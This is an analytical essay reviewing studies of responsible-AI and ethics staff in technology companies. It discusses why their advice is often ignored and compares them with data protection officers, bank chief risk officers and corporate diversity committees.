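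Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, mostly in the United States, in late 2019. Eleven volunteered to work on responsible AI on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. Most described employers that acted only when the press or a regulator pushed them. Some got managers' attention by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. By October 2020, some of the interviewees had left their employers.

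The third study, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), is the most informative about personal risk. The researchers contacted more than 150 people and got 25 interviews, four of them with machine-learning staff who did not specialise in ethics. They also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars. Their main finding was that ethics staff had little authority and so had to persuade people, often at some risk to their careers. A man the researchers call Dave left a company where he had started the ethics work after realising that if a problem surfaced around a launch, he would have to be the whistle-blower, with "no protections in place". Many interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as a warning. They thought the risk was greatest for people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work.

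### How good advice gets lost

Product teams often consulted ethics staff only after they had trained a model and were preparing to launch. By then, a suggestion that would have been easy to adopt during planning meant a delay, and the team resented it. Gabriel, an ethics worker with a background in philosophy, told Ali and colleagues that earlier contact would remove most of this anger, and wondered why teams came so late. One likely reason is that nobody required them to come earlier. Academics had repeatedly criticised one director's part of a large technology company for racial bias in its algorithms, but he said he had never needed the company's fairness team, because small teams could not audit every product and problems "rarely surface".

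Performance targets make the delay worse. A product manager who postpones a launch for a month misses this quarter's target but gets no credit for any harm the postponement prevents. James, an intern, was asked to help prove that a social platform would lose more money by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence strong enough to convince the company, which needed no such proof to leave the activity alone.

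Many ethics staff responded by looking for a measure of their own. Dave thought it "would have just changed everything" if a chief executive had made fairness one of the company's main targets. But when ethics staff gave engineers tools for comparing a model's performance across groups, the engineers asked whether they needed to reach 80% or 85%, and often nobody could say. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed thought a misleading measure was more dangerous than none. The maker of the health-risk software that disadvantaged Black patients had also used a precise but wrong target.

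Without authority or a target, ethics staff depended on the goodwill of product teams. Dave found out who had influence in each team and made sure they attended when he presented his results. Another interviewee, Kate, avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. These approaches can work well with a willing team, but ethics staff sometimes gave up on indifferent or hostile ones. As a result, the products that most needed a review could be the least likely to get one.

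Kate's approach also limits which problems she can raise. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), based on interviews with 26 AI ethics professionals, found that they made progress by presenting ethics as preparation for regulation or as quality control. These arguments give them few grounds to object to a product that is lawful and works as intended, which might be true of a chatbot that lonely people can't stop talking to.

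Reorganisations can destroy the goodwill that ethics staff have built up. James had three bosses in a three-month internship and had trouble finding out what his team had already tried. When a company moves a product team, an ethics adviser may lose the one manager who consulted them early. An officer who must formally approve the product would at least keep that power under the new manager. But companies can also eliminate formal structures, as Microsoft did with its Ethics and Society team in 2023.

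### What newer studies add

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent account, reviews 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. Its findings are more encouraging about the number of people doing this work than about their influence. In the early studies, a few enthusiasts typically did the work when they could. Studies published since 2023 more often describe specialist jobs, regular tests for bias and routine record-keeping, which some companies now include in employees' performance targets.

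In one study in the review, Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and they thought the industry had come to treat AI ethics as more important. Interviewing the same people avoids a problem with comparing old studies to new ones, which can mislead because the researchers may have talked to different kinds of people.

However, more than 120 of the review's 161 papers mention that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Staff still complain of too little time, money and help, especially in start-ups. Review boards remain fairly rare and often lack clear authority. These findings are consistent with the signs of progress, since a company that used to have no one testing for bias may now have two people to cover a hundred product teams. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, which makes its unflattering findings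 about the industry more credible.

Two studies from 2026 suggest that the old complaints persist. In *Beyond the Algorithm*, several practitioners described "ethical fatigue", the exhaustion of arguing for fairness in an organisation that rewards speed. One said that ethics "always takes a back seat to delivery". In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong blames competition. He argues that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft can keep their ethics policies and committees but leave them with little influence by hurrying launches. Unlike in ethics washing, the company may have made its commitments sincerely. The argument fits the interviews, but his evidence consists of public documents about four companies that all faced intense competition. Showing that competition was the cause would also require studying companies that faced less of it.

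### Who is missing from the interviews

The interview studies in the review by Deng and colleagues had an average of 27 participants, who were not chosen at random. Rakova and colleagues asked interviewees to recommend others, which builds trust but can produce a sample of like-minded people. Many of the people Ali and colleagues contacted refused to talk, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from their company's lawyers. Those who did talk may have been unusually frustrated, or the people with the worst stories may have been unable to tell them, as at OpenAI before May 2024. It is therefore hard to say whether the studies make the job look better or worse than it is.

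Ali and colleagues told participants that they were interested in barriers and challenges, which invites people to describe them. Product managers might have described the same disputes differently, or not at all. When the researchers asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies, six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

For these reasons, 120 papers that report the same problem are not 120 independent tests of it. About 130 of the 161 studies included participants from the United States and only nine included anyone from Asia, so they provide almost no evidence about China's compulsory committees. Few of the studies focused on generative AI, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

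Interviews are still a good way to learn how a review fails. People with different jobs and employers described late consultations and launch pressure over several years, so these problems are probably common. But 25 interviews can't show what share of reviews fail, and an ethics worker usually can't know how many people a product would have hurt if it hadn't been changed.

Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) came closer to measuring results by surveying people who audit algorithms about what happened to their advice. According to Ali and colleagues, 80% said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented. Advisory boards told Gartner almost the opposite, but both results could be right, because an auditor who had made fifty recommendations and seen one ignored would count towards the 80%.

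### Data protection officers

Since 2018, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required many organisations to appoint a data protection officer to oversee compliance. This applies to most public bodies, and to companies whose main business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale.

The GDPR's rules on data protection officers address nearly every complaint that AI ethics staff raised in interviews. The organisation must involve the officer in good time, provide the resources the job needs and let the officer report directly to the highest level of management. It may not tell officers how to do their job, or dismiss or penalise them for doing it. The officer can have other duties as long as they don't create a conflict of interest. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a conflict can arise if the officer also decides why and how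 the organisation processes personal data. A chief AI officer who also judges the ethics of the company's AI has a similar conflict.

The GDPR does not give the data protection officer a veto, though some organisations do. In *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025), interviewees described staff responsible for areas like data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility who could block projects. Well-established oversight generally existed only where the law required it, and just one interviewee knew of an AI-specific body with formal authority. Even the strong offices usually stopped checking a project once they had approved it, but an AI system that changes after release would need continued checks.

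Some data protection officers do not get the working conditions that the law requires. In a coordinated inquiry that the European Data Protection Board reported in 2024, 25 national authorities collected more than 17,000 replies from organisations and their officers. Most answers were encouraging, but the authorities also found officers who lacked resources, had conflicting duties or did not report to top management. The replies describe working conditions and do not show how many privacy violations the officers prevented.

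Legal scholars disagree about how much privacy offices achieve. Bamberger and Mulligan, whose research Rakova and colleagues discuss, found that vague privacy laws could strengthen privacy officers, because companies had to rely on the officers' judgement about what the law required. Waldman, whom Deng and colleagues cite, found that companies could satisfy similar laws with procedures that changed little. Vague rules probably allow both outcomes, because a determined officer can interpret them strictly, but a company can avoid this by hiring someone more lenient.

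A similar law for AI ethics officers would help with only some of the problems in this history. Dave might have stayed in his job if his employer could not have punished him for delivering bad news. But an employer can still dismiss a protected officer for a reason unrelated to the job, so in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's three safety researchers, the two sides would still disagree about the real reason. The protection also covers only the officer, not the rest of the team. A data protection officer who objects can usually point to a rule and a regulator able to impose fines, while an ethics officer often has to object to something lawful.

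### Bank risk officers

A bank's chief risk officer has a job much like the one ethics officers want, which is to tell colleagues to stop doing something profitable. In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) compared American banks during the crisis of 2007 and 2008 by whom this officer reported to, controlling for differences such as the size and independence of the board of directors. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly better share returns and return on equity, which mostly meant smaller losses, than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else.

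This is some of the best evidence for giving ethics officers a direct line to the directors, but it does not prove that the reporting line protected the banks. Directors who were already cautious may have both wanted to hear from the risk officer and avoided bad loans. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) found a similar pattern with a broader measure. American banking groups with strong, independent risk management before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it and less exposure to extreme losses.

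Appointing a risk officer may do harm. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) studied 157 large banks from 1995 to 2010 and linked the appointment of chief risk officers to greater use of new and risky derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a loan or an exchange rate. They suggest this happened because many risk officers saw their job as earning more from risk, and because traders may have watched themselves less carefully once somebody else was watching them. Metcalf and colleagues cite this study to warn that ethics procedures may backfire too. The study also supports the fear of Gartner's Frank Buytendijk that employees will leave ethics to the ethics officer.

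The findings are compatible because Pernell and colleagues studied what happened after banks appointed a risk officer, while Aebi and colleagues compared the officers' reporting lines. Appointing a risk officer could encourage risk-taking at the typical bank even if banks whose officer reported to the directors did better than the rest.

Reporting to the board may help an ethics officer less than it helps a bank's risk officer. When a bank makes reckless loans, its shareholders eventually lose money, so directors have a selfish reason to listen to the risk officer. When hospital software gives sick patients low scores, the patients bear most of the harm, and the company that sold it may never notice. To act on a warning about those patients, directors have to care about people outside the company, or at least fear a lawsuit. Banks also have decades of data on how often borrowers fail to repay,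 while an ethics officer trying to predict how a new chatbot will affect lonely teenagers has nothing comparable.

### Diversity staff and committees

The most useful comparison may be with the staff and committees that companies set up to get more women and Black people into management. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, combined workforce figures that 708 private American workplaces sent to the government between 1971 and 2002 with a survey of when each workplace introduced various diversity measures. This allowed them to estimate how the make-up of management changed after a workplace appointed full-time diversity staff or created a committee, controlling for its other policies and for economic conditions.

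| Measure | Change in white women's odds of being managers | Change in Black women's odds | Change in Black men's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |

These are changes in odds, so they sound larger than they are. If Black women held 2% of a workplace's management jobs, a 27% rise in their odds would bring them to about 2.5%. If white women held 30%, a 19% rise would bring them to about 34%. These gains are modest, but diversity training, a much more popular measure, did little by itself. Training and mentoring also worked better in workplaces that had made somebody responsible for results.

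The finding suggests that an AI ethics course at a company with no ethics officer will achieve more if a particular person or committee has to follow it up. They could, for instance, ask each product team every quarter what it has changed.

However, Dobbin, Schrage and Kalev (2015) later examined 816 workplaces over 30 years and found that some rules meant to prevent discrimination reduced diversity instead. Managers seemed to resist measures that limited their discretion, such as compulsory job tests. Such rules worked better when diversity managers or federal regulators monitored the results. Engineers at an AI company might similarly evade a compulsory checklist unless somebody competent reads the answers.

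The legal scholar Lauren Edelman drew a more pessimistic lesson from the personnel offices that grew after the United States banned discrimination at work. As Deng and colleagues explain, companies adopted procedures that courts accepted as evidence of good faith, even where little had changed. An ethics board could protect a company in the same way. After an accident, the company's lawyers could cite the board's meetings without mentioning that managers had ignored the board's advice.

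AI ethics committees may also have weaker effects than diversity committees. A company can count its female managers every year, and American employers above a certain size have to report the figures to the government. Federal contractors could also face a government review of their hiring. An AI ethics committee usually has no comparable measure or government review. It may also have only two weeks to influence a launch, while a diversity committee can spend years changing whom a company promotes. The estimates for diversity committees could also be somewhat too high, since a company might create a committee when its leaders have already decided to promote more women.

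To repeat the 2006 study with AI ethics boards, a researcher would need to know when several hundred companies set up their boards, what powers each board had, and how much harm the companies' products did before and afterwards. Companies could quickly supply the first two facts, but measuring harm would take a common reporting form, like the one that let Kalev and colleagues follow the same workplaces for three decades. The form could start with simple figures, such as how often a hiring tool or a fraud detector errs for each group of people.
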